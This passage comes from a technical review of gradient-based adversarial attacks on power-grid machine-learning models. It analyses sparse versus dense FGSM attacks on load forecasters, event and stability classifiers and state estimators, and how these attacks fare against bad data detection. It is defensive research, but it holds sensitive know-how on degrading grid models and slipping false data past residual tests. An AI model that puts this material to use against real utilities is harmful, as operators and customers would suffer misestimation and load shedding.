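where both sums run over S. This step has the direction of the raw gradient. In the example, scaling the raw step so that its largest change is 0.1 gives a gain of 0.625, less than the sign step's 0.7. Scaling it to the same L2 length as the sign step gives 0.707, slightly more. The printed update is therefore a sensible answer to a problem with an L0 limit and an L2 limit, except that it leaves out the division by √(Σg²).

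Without that division, the step length depends on the size of the gradient, which varies from one input to the next. In logistic regression with cross-entropy loss, the slope for each feature is its weight multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct class. For a feature with a weight of 4 and an ε of 0.1, the raw step is 0.2 when p is 0.5 but only 0.004 when p is 0.99. The sign step is 0.1 in both cases. The raw version barely changes inputs that the model classifies with confidence, and a network with 97.5% accuracy probably has many of those. It can change inputs near a boundary by far more than ε. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that fast gradient value does not limit the change to any one pixel.

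Something similar happens in forecasting if the loss is the squared error. Its gradient is proportional to the model's existing error, so a forecast off by 10% receives a step ten times as large as one off by 1%, other things being equal. If the forecast is perfect, the gradient is zero and neither version of the attack can change the input.

Raw gradients are not a poor choice in general. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) compares sign and raw-gradient updates in an attack on image classifiers that takes many small steps and caps the total change to each pixel. After ten steps, transferred attacks on a network trained to resist them succeeded 18.14% of the time with signs and 18.81% with raw gradients. The cap keeps ε meaningful with either update.

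It is therefore unclear from the paper how much ε = 0.1 changed the voltage signals in the 2018 results. If the experiments followed the printed formula, the changes could have been much smaller or much larger than 0.1. If the formula is a misprint and the code used the sign of the gradient, each altered sample changed by exactly 0.1. The deviations in the forecasting experiment do not show which version was used, because they would grow in proportion to ε under either one. Comparing these numbers with later ones requires the perturbed data or the code.

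### How far the experiments reach

The attack takes its gradients from a surrogate, so it is white-box only with respect to that surrogate. Against the target it is a transfer attack, close to what Hosseini and colleagues call the "blind" setting, in which the attacker has similar data but cannot query the model. The reported damage therefore depends on both the target's weakness and the surrogate's quality. A white-box attack on the target itself would probably have done more damage, so the figures are a poor guide to the worst case.

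An attacker's surrogate model depends on the data used to train it. In a follow-up on load forecasting, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) trained the surrogate on the same data as the target and acknowledged that less data, or different data, could weaken the attack. An outsider is unlikely to have a utility's own training set.

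Both 2018 experiments use simulated data and small models. Simulated voltage signals are cleaner than recorded ones, and a training set of 800 or fewer includes little of the variety that a real meter would record. Real data could make the attacks harder or easier. A network trained on more varied signals might learn decision boundaries that are harder to cross, but real signals might also lie closer to those boundaries.

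Chen, Tan and Deka did not test the altered data against any form of bad data detection. The residual test would help little here, because neither model's inputs pass through the state estimator. Simpler checks would apply, such as a limit on how much a room's temperature can change in ten minutes. Such a check may be especially likely to catch a sparse attack on a time series, because the attack can alter one reading without changing those next to it.

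The forecaster's inputs also overlap. Each reading stays in the two-hour window for 12 successive forecasts, but the algorithm alters one input at a time. If it runs separately for each forecast, it may raise the 10:00 temperature in one window, leave it unchanged in the next and lower it in the one after. No single set of false readings could produce all three inputs. An attack limited to one value per reading would have less freedom, so the table of forecast errors may overstate what a consistent attack could do.

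The experiments tested two small neural networks of a kind that engineers were proposing for the grid, too few to support the abstract's claim that most current machine-learning algorithms in power systems are vulnerable. They did show that both networks, though accurate on clean data, made many more mistakes after a single gradient step. Nobody had shown that before, and it suggested that accuracy on clean data was an incomplete test.

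### What later work kept

The follow-up papers studied the same question with mostly different methods. Chen, Tan and Zhang again used a surrogate, but they replaced the single raw-gradient step with repeated sign steps under an L∞ limit, altered only temperatures and used real load data from Switzerland. They also changed the objective. The 2018 attack maximises the loss, which requires the true load, and that is unknown when the forecast is made. The 2019 attack pushes the forecast itself up or down, so it doesn't need the true load and still has a direction to step in when the forecast is exactly right.

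A limit on the number of altered inputs remained mainly as an option. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, list three possible limits on the attacker, each matched to a different kind of detection: the number of altered entries (L0), the average deviation and the largest deviation. Their update moves each temperature in the direction of its gradient's sign, then brings the result back within the chosen limit. This works poorly with an L0 limit because all the changes are the same size after one sign step from the true data, which leaves no basis for choosing which ones to keep.

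Later work on classifiers used other data and other attacks. *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* applied FGSM and the saliency map attack to voltages from three buses. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition* (2022) returned to the original task and cites the 2018 paper. Zhang and colleagues mention an objection from research on power quality classifiers that neither L0 nor L∞ is a suitable measure for attacks on these classifiers. That objection would rule out both the sparse attack of 2018 and plain FGSM.

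The sparse step reappears without either ambiguity in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting Attacks* (2025). The algorithm there ranks entries by the absolute value of the gradient, moves the top n according to the gradient's sign, and clips the result to limit how far each entry can be from its true value. It repeats this K times, selecting the top n again each round. The limit of n therefore applies to each round, and the finished attack may have changed up to K × n inputs.

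## When few changes are enough in classification and forecasting, 2019 to 2026

The 2018 experiments used the same sparse step against a classifier and a forecaster. A forecast shifts with every change to the input, while a classifier's label changes only once the attack eliminates its margin, which is the gap between the chosen class's score and the next-highest score.

### A threshold for labels, a sliding scale for forecasts

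This example again uses the score with weights (4, −3, 2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and an ε of 0.2. Raising the score helps the wrong class, and the right class leads by a margin of 1.2. A forecaster with the same weights returns the score itself as its forecast.

| Inputs changed | Margin left | Label | Shift in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Right | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.2 | Wrong | 1.4 |
| 3 | −0.6 | Wrong | 1.8 |

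The first change has no visible effect on the classifier, the second flips the label, and the third is unnecessary. The forecaster's error increases most with the first change and a little less with each one after it.

For a linear classifier with two classes the rule is exact. With the slopes sorted from steepest to shallowest and m for the margin, k changes flip the label only if

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₖ|) > m.

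In the example, an input with a margin above 2.2 would withstand even FGSM. Accuracy under attack therefore depends on how the margins vary across the test data. If most of them lie between 0.8 and 1.4, one change barely lowers accuracy, but a second lowers it sharply.

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own margin and slopes, and the one with the smallest margin is not always the easiest to reach. For example, if each input can change by 0.2, a rival that trails by 1.2 and has a slope of 1 on each of six inputs can only tie with the leading class, even when all six inputs change. Another rival that trails by 1.5 but has a slope of 8 on a single input can overtake the leading class with one change, which gains 1.6.

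The size of the change needed to fool a classifier of grid events varies a lot with the class. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Network-based Power System Event Classification Models*, Cheng, Yamashita and Yu (2022) attacked networks that read data from phasor measurement units, devices that record voltage, current and frequency across the US transmission grid. The networks classify each 12-second record as normal operation, a voltage event, a frequency event or an oscillation. The attack had full access to the model and could change every reading. Getting a normal record classified as one of the three events took a change with an average L2 norm of 3.2 to 3.9. Getting an oscillation classified as normal also took 3.2, but a voltage event took 9.05, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the strong impulses in voltage data.

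The grid that relies on a forecast has a threshold, even though the forecaster has none. In 2019, Chen and colleagues attacked Swiss load forecasts from three networks by changing each temperature by up to 4 °F. The forecast error (MAPE) rose from 1.5–1.7% to 9.0–13.1%, depending on the network and the method.

The researchers then simulated an operator scheduling seven generators from the false forecasts, with a 3% reserve. Over ten weeks, attacks that lowered the forecast led to load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers, on 27% of days if they used a surrogate model and 31% if they queried the target. The generators also failed to follow steep changes in load on 86% to 90% of days, but the results table omits clean forecasts, so it is unclear how many of these failures the attacks caused. Attacks that raised the forecast mainly cost money, because the operator started unneeded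 generators.

### What the loss does to the gradient

For a forecast f and a true value y, the squared error is (f − y)² and its gradient is

2(f − y)∇f,

where ∇f lists the slopes of the forecast itself. The factor 2(f − y) is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect which k inputs L0-FGSM picks. Its sign sets the direction: the attack pushes a forecast that is too high further up, and one that is too low further down.

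An attacker who doesn't know y might substitute the model's own clean forecast, but then f − y is zero and there is nothing to rank. Chen and colleagues used the forecast itself as the objective, which avoids this problem because its gradient is ∇f. An attacker could also start from slightly disturbed inputs, so that f and y differ.

When a model forecasts several hours at once, the gradient adds up one term per hour, and hours with a large existing error weigh more. Suppose input A has a slope of 4 on the first hour's forecast, where the error is 1 MW, and input B has a slope of 3 on the second hour's, where the error is 2 MW. Their gradient entries are 8 and 12, so the attack picks B, although changing A would move a forecast further.

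For a classifier with two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

−(1 − p)∇m,

where p is the model's probability for the correct class and ∇m lists the slopes of the margin. As in logistic regression, the factor 1 − p weakens the raw-gradient step when the model is confident, but not the sign step, unless the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. In the six-input example, a margin of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.77. With two changes and an ε of 0.2, the raw step raises the score by 1.16 and just fails to flip the label, whereas the sign step raises it by 1.4 and succeeds. At a margin of 3, the raw step would gain only 0.24 and the sign step still 1.4.

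When there are several rival classes, the loss gradient mixes their slopes in proportion to their probabilities, so a sparse attack can split its few changes among rivals and fail to change the label. Suppose two equally likely rivals both trail the predicted class by 1.2. One gains from inputs 1 and 2, with slopes of 4 and 3, and the other gains from inputs 3 and 4, with the same slopes. With k = 2 and a step of 0.2 per input, the loss gradient selects inputs 1 and 3, each rival gains 0.8, and the label stays the same. Changing inputs 1 and 2 would have raised the first rival by 1.4, enough to change the label. A dense attack avoids this problem here because it changes all four inputs.

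Confidence thus gives some protection to a classifier, because it goes with a wide margin, but none to a forecaster. *INTARG* (2026) tests an attack on streaming forecasts with two power-related datasets. The attack disturbs only a few time steps, chosen because the model is confident there and the expected impact is high.

### Steep slopes on a few inputs

A sparse attack that changes k of n inputs at the same ε as FGSM achieves more than k/n of FGSM's shift only if those k inputs have steeper slopes than the rest.

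Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) ran the most direct test of this condition on grid data in *Cyber Resilience of Three-phase Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Adversarial Attack*. They attacked load forecasts for individual buildings, using L0-FGSM's selection rule in several rounds. Each forecast uses 72 hours of past load, a time index and four weather variables, and the attacker could change only the 288 weather values. The researchers assumed that the attacker could query the model but not see its internal workings.

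They compared the sparse attack with a greedy attack that, in each round, picks the most influential weather variable and changes all 72 of its values. The table shows how much each attack increased the mean squared error for three of the seven building types. The LSTM is a recurrent network designed to retain information over long sequences, and the CNN-LSTM adds layers that detect local patterns.

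| Building and network | One variable (72 values) | 12 steepest values | 72 steepest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-service restaurant, LSTM | 1.92 | 2.44 | 3.87 |
| Full-service restaurant, CNN-LSTM | 2.54 | 4.26 | 6.15 |
| Small hotel, LSTM | 1.81 | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Small hotel, CNN-LSTM | 3.42 | 3.93 | 6.06 |
| Standard house, LSTM | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Standard house, CNN-LSTM | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

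A few weather values mattered far more than the rest. Across all 14 combinations of building and network, changing 12 values per round caused 42% to 75% of the increase in squared error that changing 72 did. If the clean errors were small, this corresponds to roughly 65% to 87% of the shift in the forecast. If the forecast had been equally sensitive to every value, changing 12 would have produced a sixth of the shift and less than 3% of the increase in squared error.

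Because the limit of 12 applies to each round, the total stays close to 12 only if the ranking hardly changes between rounds, as it would in a nearly linear model. Chao and colleagues report neither the total nor the value of ε in their case study, and they don't compare their results with changing 12 values picked at random.

They then used false forecasts for seven buses in a plan to restore a simulated 123-bus network after a blackout, and checked whether the plan would work with the actual loads. The plan divides the network into four sections, and three of them failed. The size of the error did not determine which sections failed. One failed with an error of 6 kW in 1,475 kW (0.4%), while another withstood an error of 21 kW in 669 kW during its first stage because its main generator had spare capacity.

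Ordinary forecast errors are often larger than that. The Swiss models of 2019 had errors of at least 1.5% on clean data, and single buildings are usually harder to predict than a whole country. Chao and colleagues assume that the clean forecast is exact, so their plan leaves almost no room for error and might well fail even without an attack.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn from Adversarial Examples*, tested attacks that change only one value per input window. They chose the value and the size of its change with a search that repeatedly queries the model. For comparison, they ran FGSM, with full access to the model, on every value in the window. Of their four series, only German electricity consumption concerns the grid. The table shows results for a convolutional network, with changes of up to 20% of the inputs' average range. The measure is the root relative squared error,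 which equals 1 when a forecast is no better than always predicting the average.

| Series | Clean | One value changed | All values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German electricity consumption | 0.591 | 0.917 | 1.298 |
| New Zealand temperatures | 0.335 | 0.488 | 1.071 |
| Dollar–yuan exchange rate | 0.081 | 0.085 | 0.132 |
| Oil price | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.096 |

For electricity, one false value did 46% as much damage as the dense attack. The share was 21% for temperatures, 8% for the exchange rate and 6% for oil. Two recurrent networks showed the same contrast, with 54% and 58% for electricity and at most 4% for oil. Perhaps the price models' inputs overlap more, which would let a network spread its weight over several nearly identical inputs.

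A change of 20% of the range is large for a single reading. At 5%, the one-value attack raised the convolutional network's error on electricity only from 0.591 to 0.648. A search also has an advantage over L0-FGSM because it tries out the candidates. Xiao and colleagues' results therefore show the most one change can achieve, not what a change chosen by gradient ranking would achieve.

Some results that seem to show concentrated slopes are due to larger changes. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) describes an attack on energy forecasters built on large language models. Altering 40% of the time steps did almost as much harm as altering all of them, but each altered step was changed more. The forecasts still explained 61% of the variance in the true values.

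### Shallow slopes on many inputs

A dense attack can succeed without any steep slopes, because many tiny effects add up. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) shows how much the number of inputs may matter. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues attacked two kinds of model with full access to both. An LSTM forecast a single wind farm's output for the next eight hours from eight predicted wind speeds and the past twelve hours of output. A convolutional network forecast the output of all of Germany from five weather maps of 100 by 85 cells for each hour. The attack took 100 small sign steps and could change every wind speed by up to 0.5 m/s (ε = 0.15 on the standardised scale).

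| | Single farm | All of Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speeds open to change | 8 | 42,500 per forecast hour |
| Error on clean data | 12.90% | 5.24% |
| Error with random noise | 13.01% | 5.22% |
| Error under attack | 15.30% | 46.18% |

The errors are root mean square errors as a share of installed capacity. Random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect on either model, even though the researchers drew it 100 times and kept the most harmful draw.

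The attack on the national model had a far larger effect than an equal change in real wind could. Heinrich and colleagues limited changes in wind speed to 0.5 m/s because a change of that size should never alter the output of a common turbine by more than 10% of its rated power. If the national model had responded to the altered wind as such turbines do, its error could not have exceeded about 15%, but the actual error was three times that. The farm model's error stayed well within its bound of about 23%, and in one example the attack needed changes 20 times larger to bring the forecast close to a target. With changes that large, the altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the false forecast, so the model was mostly responding to a different wind.

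The researchers suspect that the number of inputs explains the gap. With ε fixed at 0.15, the largest possible change has an L2 norm of 0.42 for eight inputs and 31 for 42,500. But the two models also differ in architecture, country and what they predict, and the farm model also used past output, which the attack did not change. An experiment that varied only the resolution of the maps would separate these causes.

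A model that is vulnerable to dense attacks is not necessarily vulnerable to sparse ones. If the slopes in the national model were all equal and its response linear, changing one cell in ten would move the forecast by only 4 or 5 points of capacity. A sparse attack could move it further if the slopes were unequal, but Heinrich and colleagues did not measure how much they vary.

The event classifiers of 2022 have even more inputs. A record from the eastern US grid contains 257,760 readings (four quantities from 179 measurement units at 360 moments), and one from the western grid contains 59,040. FGSM changed every reading by the same amount. At an ε of 0.1, the accuracy of all four versions of the classifier fell below 50%. A classifier that always answered "voltage event" would have been right for 72% of the eastern records and 52% of the western ones.

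Much smaller steps were enough for FGSM to fool the plain version of the classifier on half the eastern records. The changes had an average L2 norm of 5.95, and dividing by the square root of the number of readings gives an ε of about 0.012. The inputs appear to be standardised, because the one record that Cheng and colleagues print has exactly the norm of standardised data. If so, each reading moved by about 1.2% of a standard deviation.

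If the slopes were equal, an attack on 1% of these readings, or about 2,600, would need an ε 100 times as large, which is 1.2 standard deviations. Steeper slopes on some readings would reduce the required ε, but the study tested only dense attacks.

### Curvature, room to move and scale

L0-FGSM predicts its gain from the slopes at the starting point, so those slopes must hold over the whole step. One way to check is to compare FGSM with an attack that takes many small steps under the same limit and recomputes the gradient each time. If the two attacks do equal damage, the model's response is probably close to linear. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the damage was almost identical on every series when values could change by 5% of their range. At 20% it was still similar on most series, but on electricity one of the recurrent networks had an error of 1.13 after a single step and 1.40 after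 repeated steps.

The event classifiers show the same pattern. To fool the plain version on half the eastern records, FGSM needed an average perturbation norm of 5.95, and an attack with repeated steps needed 5.37. Against the version that best withstood the attacks, they needed 27.3 and 13.2. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original input, which is a poorer guide to a point about five times as far away.

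This is a particular problem for sparse attacks because they have to move the input further. With equal slopes, a sparse step that changes k of n inputs needs an L2 length √(n/k) times that of FGSM to match its gain. An attack on 1% of the inputs therefore moves the input ten times as far. The difference shrinks as the slopes become more unequal.

The attack must also choose inputs that it can change. Choosing an input already at the end of its range wastes one of the k changes, and Grad0 accounts for this when ranking inputs. In forecasting, calendar inputs such as the hour of the day or the day of the week may have a steep slope, but a false value would be obvious, so both load forecasting studies leave them unchanged. An attack that ranks all inputs without such a restriction may overstate what a few credible changes can do.

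A falsified past reading should also keep the same value from one forecast to the next. The 2018 algorithm did not require this, and *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that existing attacks, including those that select only critical time steps, still compute a separate perturbation for each input window. An attack that makes one change per window could therefore produce many false readings over a week.

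Finally, the ranking depends on the scale of the inputs. Suppose a load forecast rises by 10 MW per degree and by 2 MW per percentage point of humidity. Temperature has the steeper slope in these units. If the temperature data span 10 degrees and the humidity data span 80 points, and both are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the slopes become 100 and 160 and humidity ranks first. Both rankings are valid, because each goes with a different limit on input changes. An ε of 0.05 on the scaled data allows changes of half a degree in temperature and four points in humidity, which shift the forecast by 5 MW and 8 MW respectively.

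When changes are scaled by the range, a change counts as small if it is small compared with the input's usual variation. This is reasonable, but an operator might use a different standard. An input that varies a lot over a year may vary little within an hour, so a change that is modest on the annual scale may stand out within that hour.

### Finding the steep slopes from outside

An attacker without the model's gradient has to find the important inputs some other way, and choosing the wrong ones weakens an attack on a classifier more than one on a forecaster. In the six-input example, if the attacker relies on a surrogate and changes inputs 1 and 4 instead of 1 and 2, the score rises by 1.0 instead of 1.4. That still shifts the forecast by 71% of the maximum, but it isn't enough to change a label with a margin of 1.2.

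The published results fit this pattern, though they come from dense attacks. In the 2019 load forecasting study, attacks computed on a surrogate raised the forecast error to between 9.0% and 12.7%. Attacks that estimated the gradient by querying the target raised it to between 11.7% and 13.1%, so using a surrogate weakened the attack only slightly. The loss was much larger for event classifiers. Cheng, Yu and Follum (2025), in *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability*, trained five networks on the same records from the western grid and tried each network's adversarial examples on the others. FGSM fooled the network whose gradient it used in 87% to 100% of cases, but the other networks in only 20% on average. The two highest transfer rates, 61% and 40%, were between two versions of the same architecture.

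Chen and colleagues also used the same type of network for the surrogate and the target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between labels and forecasts. Both studies trained the surrogate on the target's own data.

An attacker who can query the model doesn't need a surrogate, but the number of queries grows with the number of inputs. The standard way to estimate the gradient is to raise each input slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the two results, which takes two queries per input. The 288 weather values in the restoration study therefore require 576 queries per round. The event classifiers of 2025 take 57,600 values per record from 40 measurement units, so ranking every value would require 115,200 queries.

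Cheng and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per record and also limited the size and noisiness of the changes. A method that tries one reading at a time could test less than 2% of the readings in 1,000 queries, and it succeeded on 4% to 13% of records, depending on the network. A method that estimates only the signs of the gradient succeeded on 29% to 58%, and combining it with a surrogate raised this to 36% to 65%. The signs are enough to run FGSM, but L0-FGSM also requires finding the steepest slopes.

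## Whether changing few inputs avoids detection: the debate since 2021

At the same ε, a sparse attack does less damage than FGSM, and an attacker without the gradient has to work harder to find the right inputs. The usual argument for it is that false values in a few readings are harder to notice. Researchers disagree about whether this holds for grid data, partly because "undetected" can mean three things:

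- A person looking at the data sees nothing wrong.
- Bad data detection raises no alarm, because the readings still agree with one another closely enough.
- A learned detector, which is a model trained to recognise false data, labels the readings as normal.

An attack can pass one of these checks and fail another. If one of three meters on a line reads slightly high, few operators would be suspicious, but the residual test can raise an alarm. If all three read too high by the same amount, the test raises no alarm, but an operator who knows that the line should be carrying less might notice the error.

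Image research mostly relies on the human eye to judge whether a change is noticeable, but even there the standard is unsettled. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) notes that some researchers require an invisible change, while others accept a visible one confined to a small patch. A person can at least see when a model has mislabeled a picture, but hardly anyone could spot such an error from a list of line flows.

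### The same step or the same damage

Researchers working with tabular data, where each input is a row of named quantities, often count the features an attack alters to measure how well it is hidden. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) treats a lower count as a sign that an attack is less noticeable, and measures the distance from the original data separately. A lower count also means the attacker has fewer readings to falsify.

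Those who argue that changing fewer inputs helps an attack avoid detection assume that ε, the size of the change to each altered input, stays fixed. Critics compare attacks that do equal damage, in which case changing fewer inputs usually means changing each one by more. The table shows both comparisons for a model with 100 inputs and equal slopes.

| | All 100 inputs | 10 inputs, same step | 10 inputs, same damage |
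|---|---|---|---|
| Change to each input | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| L1 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| L2 | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
| Predicted gain, relative to FGSM | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Unequal slopes help the sparse attack. Let s be the share of the total slope that belongs to the k steepest of n inputs. To match FGSM's predicted gain, the sparse attack needs a step of ε/s, which gives it an L2 size of ε√k/s. This is smaller than FGSM's ε√n only if

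s > √(k/n).

A sparse attack that changes 10 of 100 inputs has a smaller L2 size than an equally effective attack on all 100 only if the ten inputs with the steepest slopes account for more than 32% of the total slope. At exactly 32%, the two attacks have the same L2 size, but the sparse one still moves each altered input about three times as far.

Some grid models meet this condition. In the building load forecasts of Chao and colleagues, changing 12 weather values shifted the forecast roughly 65% to 87% as far as changing 72 did, which is more than √(12/72), or 41%. If the response were linear, 12 changes could match the effect of 72 with steps 1.15 to 1.5 times as large, and the L2 size would be about half to two thirds as large. For such a model, the distortion argument favours the sparse attack even at equal damage.

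The L2 size of a change is a poor guide to what a person would notice on a plot, because it ignores the order of the readings. Suppose the 100 inputs are successive samples of a smooth voltage trace. Roughness can be measured by summing the squared differences between neighbouring samples. Moving ten isolated samples by 0.03 adds 0.018 to this sum. Moving all 100 by 0.03 adds about 0.18 if each moves up or down at random, but nothing if they all move up, because neighbouring samples then move together. If the ten samples move by 0.30 to match the damage from moving all 100 by 0.03, they add 1.8 and probably show up as spikes.

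### Three meters and one quantity

The physical objection to sparse attacks is that grid readings have to agree with one another. Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity and the operator uses their average. To raise the average by 0.10, an attacker can raise one reading by 0.30 or all three by 0.10. Both changes have an L1 norm of 0.30, but changing one reading gives the lower L0.

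If the three readings agree exactly, raising them all by the same amount leaves them in agreement. Raising only one leaves residuals of 0.20, −0.10 and −0.10, whose squares add up to 0.06. If each meter has a typical error of 0.05, dividing 0.06 by the square of that error gives 24, which is above the alarm threshold of 5.99 for a 5% false alarm rate. With a typical error of 0.20, the result is only 1.5 and the readings pass the test. A single false reading can therefore go undetected, but only because the meters are noisy.

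When more meters measure the same quantity, a change to just one of them is easier to detect. With ten meters, an attacker who alters only one reading has to raise it by 1.0 to raise the average by 0.10, and the squared residuals then add up to 0.90. With only one meter, the residual is always zero, so the test cannot detect any change.

In a real network, changes that fit the network equations can escape the residual test, just as raising all three meters does here. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) adds that such changes can be small and still cause large errors in the estimated state. The total size of a change therefore does not reliably indicate how much harm it will do or whether it will raise an alarm.

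L0-FGSM chooses its changes from the model's gradient and ignores the network equations. If its changes are unrelated to those equations and the meters are equally accurate, they raise the sum of squared residuals, on average, in proportion to the square of their L2 size. In the example with 100 inputs, ten changes of 0.03 would add a tenth as much to the sum as FGSM does, and ten changes of 0.30 would add ten times as much. So even against bad data detection, changing fewer inputs makes the attack harder to detect if the step size stays the same, but easier to detect if the attack must do the same damage and the slopes are equal.

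Zhang and colleagues' objection to L0 in their 2023 survey also concerns detection. They argue that L0 allows a large error in a single reading, which an operator or an existing detector would easily spot. They make a similar point about an attack that kept each change small to stay below the alarm threshold. Since it altered only some of the readings, a check using data from the whole system might still catch it.

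This is a judgement about power data, and the survey reports no measured detection rates for sparse attacks. In L0-FGSM, if ε is well below the meters' ordinary error, the disagreement between readings may be too small to detect. The attack would then go undetected mainly because ε is small, and it may be too weak to do much damage.

### Half the buses in a voltage stability model

Song, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Smart Grid*, measured how many buses an attacker would have to falsify to mislead a stability classifier. They simulated 6,536 faults on a standard 39-bus test network modelled on the New England grid. The classifier, a convolutional network, judged whether the grid would remain stable from the voltage at every bus for one second after the fault, or 3,900 values in total. It was right 99.5% of the time on clean data.

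The researchers tried six attacks on growing numbers of buses. Most of the attacks could change each voltage by up to 0.2 per unit, or 20% of nominal voltage. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for four of the tests.

| Attack | 15 buses altered | 20 buses altered |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, full access to the model | 84.2% | 45.5% |
| FGSM, using a surrogate | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Repeated small FGSM steps, full access | 95.4% | 57.6% |
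| Learned perturbation that does not depend on the input | 99.2% | 62.8% |

Altering 20 of the 39 buses with FGSM cut accuracy to about 50%, and Song and colleagues call altering about half the buses a rule of thumb for an effective attack. Altering all 39 had almost no further effect, leaving accuracy at 45.4%. Random noise with the same 0.2 limit left accuracy at 99.3% even when applied to every bus, so the size of the changes alone does not explain the loss of accuracy.

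The rule may depend on the order in which the researchers added buses, because they always altered the first ones on a fixed list, regardless of their gradients. The sharp drop between 15 and 20 buses could mean that the attack needs about half the network, or that the buses in positions 16 to 20 have unusual influence on the classifier. An attack that chose buses by gradient might need fewer. The threshold also varies with the method, since a fifth attack, another perturbation that does not depend on the input, became effective only between 20 and 25 buses.

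A search for the smallest change that fools the classifier gives more direct evidence against sparsity. The average L2 size of the change per bus was 2.12 when the search could alter only one bus, 0.27 with 25 buses, and at most 0.16 with 30 or more. Song and colleagues call the changes for 25 buses or fewer unreasonably large because nominal voltage is 1. That seems harsh if the norm covers all 100 samples from a bus. An L2 size of 0.27 spread evenly over those samples would change each by 0.027, well below the 0.2 they allowed FGSM.

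Song and colleagues did not test bad data detection, so their study does not show that an attack on half the buses would go unnoticed. In their stable cases, voltages return to within 10% of nominal, so a 20% change could make a healthy bus look unhealthy to anyone watching the trace. Smaller changes were less effective, and the researchers chose 20% to assess the worst case.

In this set-up, changing few inputs can still mean changing many meters. L0-FGSM with k at 10% would alter 390 of the 3,900 values. Ten changes at each bus would affect all 39 voltage traces, whereas 400 changes would be enough to alter every sample at four buses. The number of meters an attacker has to falsify therefore depends on how the steepest slopes are distributed across the buses. For repeated measurements, a limit on altered buses or meters measures that burden better than k does.

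A sparse attack also does not reduce what the attacker has to know. The gradient depends on the whole input, so even an attacker who plans to change one value needs to know all 3,900 and has to act before the classifier uses them. Song and colleagues consider this requirement so strict that they rate attacks tailored to a particular input as less credible than perturbations computed in advance. Song, Tan and colleagues repeat both findings in *On Credibility of Adversarial Examples against Learning-Based Grid Voltage Stability Assessment*, a longer journal version of the study, and warn that carrying over every concern from computer vision "may hinder innovations".

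### Two results on bad data detection

Afrin and Ardakanian (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based State Estimation in Power Distribution Systems*, applied a residual test to gradient attacks. The attacks targeted a set of neural networks that estimates voltages in a distribution system, the part of the grid that delivers power to customers. The simulated system had 33 main buses, and the model received 210 readings. The residual test had a 5% false alarm rate and 48 degrees of freedom, which set the threshold at 65.17.

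The researchers compared ordinary FGSM with a variant they call Sneaky-FGSM, which leaves some readings unchanged. Both attacks used a surrogate model's gradient. Across 3,456 sets of readings, FGSM with a step of 0.11 and Sneaky-FGSM with a step of 0.3 each passed the test at least 95% of the time. The table shows the consequences. A tap change adjusts a transformer to raise or lower the voltage.

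| | No attack | FGSM, step 0.11 | Sneaky-FGSM, step 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of whether a voltage is within limits | 99.99% | 80.2% | 71.3% |
| Unnecessary tap changes in one day | 0 | 13 | 74 |
| Voltage violations caused in one day | 0 | 0 | 23 |

Sneaky-FGSM changed fewer readings than FGSM and did more harm without raising more alarms, but this is not clear evidence that changing only a few readings avoids detection. Sneaky-FGSM may change as many as 114 of the 210 readings, and it is not L0-FGSM because it does not choose them by the size of their gradient. If it changed all 114, its L2 size was about 3.2, twice FGSM's 1.6. The choice of readings evidently mattered more to this test than the total size of the change. Above a step of 0.7, however, the test caught both attacks about equally often.

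The residual test was probably lenient, because Afrin and Ardakanian used the variance of each meter's reading over a day, which includes the normal rise and fall of demand, instead of the variance of the meter's error. If a reading typically varies by 10 kW over the day but its meter is accurate to 1 kW, this choice reduces the reading's weight in the test by a factor of 100. If the false alarm rate were 5%, a 95% pass rate would mean that attacked readings trigger no more alarms than clean ones. But with these wider tolerances, clean readings might trigger far fewer alarms, and a stricter threshold could then detect the difference.

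Zografopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared FGSM attacks on images with attacks on a learned detector of false grid data. On images, increasing the step size quickly raised the success rate while the pictures stayed similar to the originals. Against the grid detector, the success rate stayed low as the step grew, and the residual crossed the alarm threshold before the attack succeeded often. Plain FGSM therefore could not reliably fool the learned detector and pass bad data detection at the same time.

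The two studies used FGSM against different kinds of targets. An attack on a detector must push its output past a threshold, but a state estimator, like a forecaster, has no such threshold. The detector study also started from false data that would already pass the residual test, and FGSM's additional changes broke the consistency that let the data pass. These differences, along with the wider tolerances in the 2023 test, may explain the contrasting results without any disagreement about how FGSM works.

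Neither study tested changing only the k inputs with the steepest slopes. L0-FGSM might fool the detector before the residual crosses the threshold if those inputs account for most of the total slope. If the slopes are nearly equal across inputs, its residual would probably cross the threshold even sooner than FGSM's.

### What a learned detector adds

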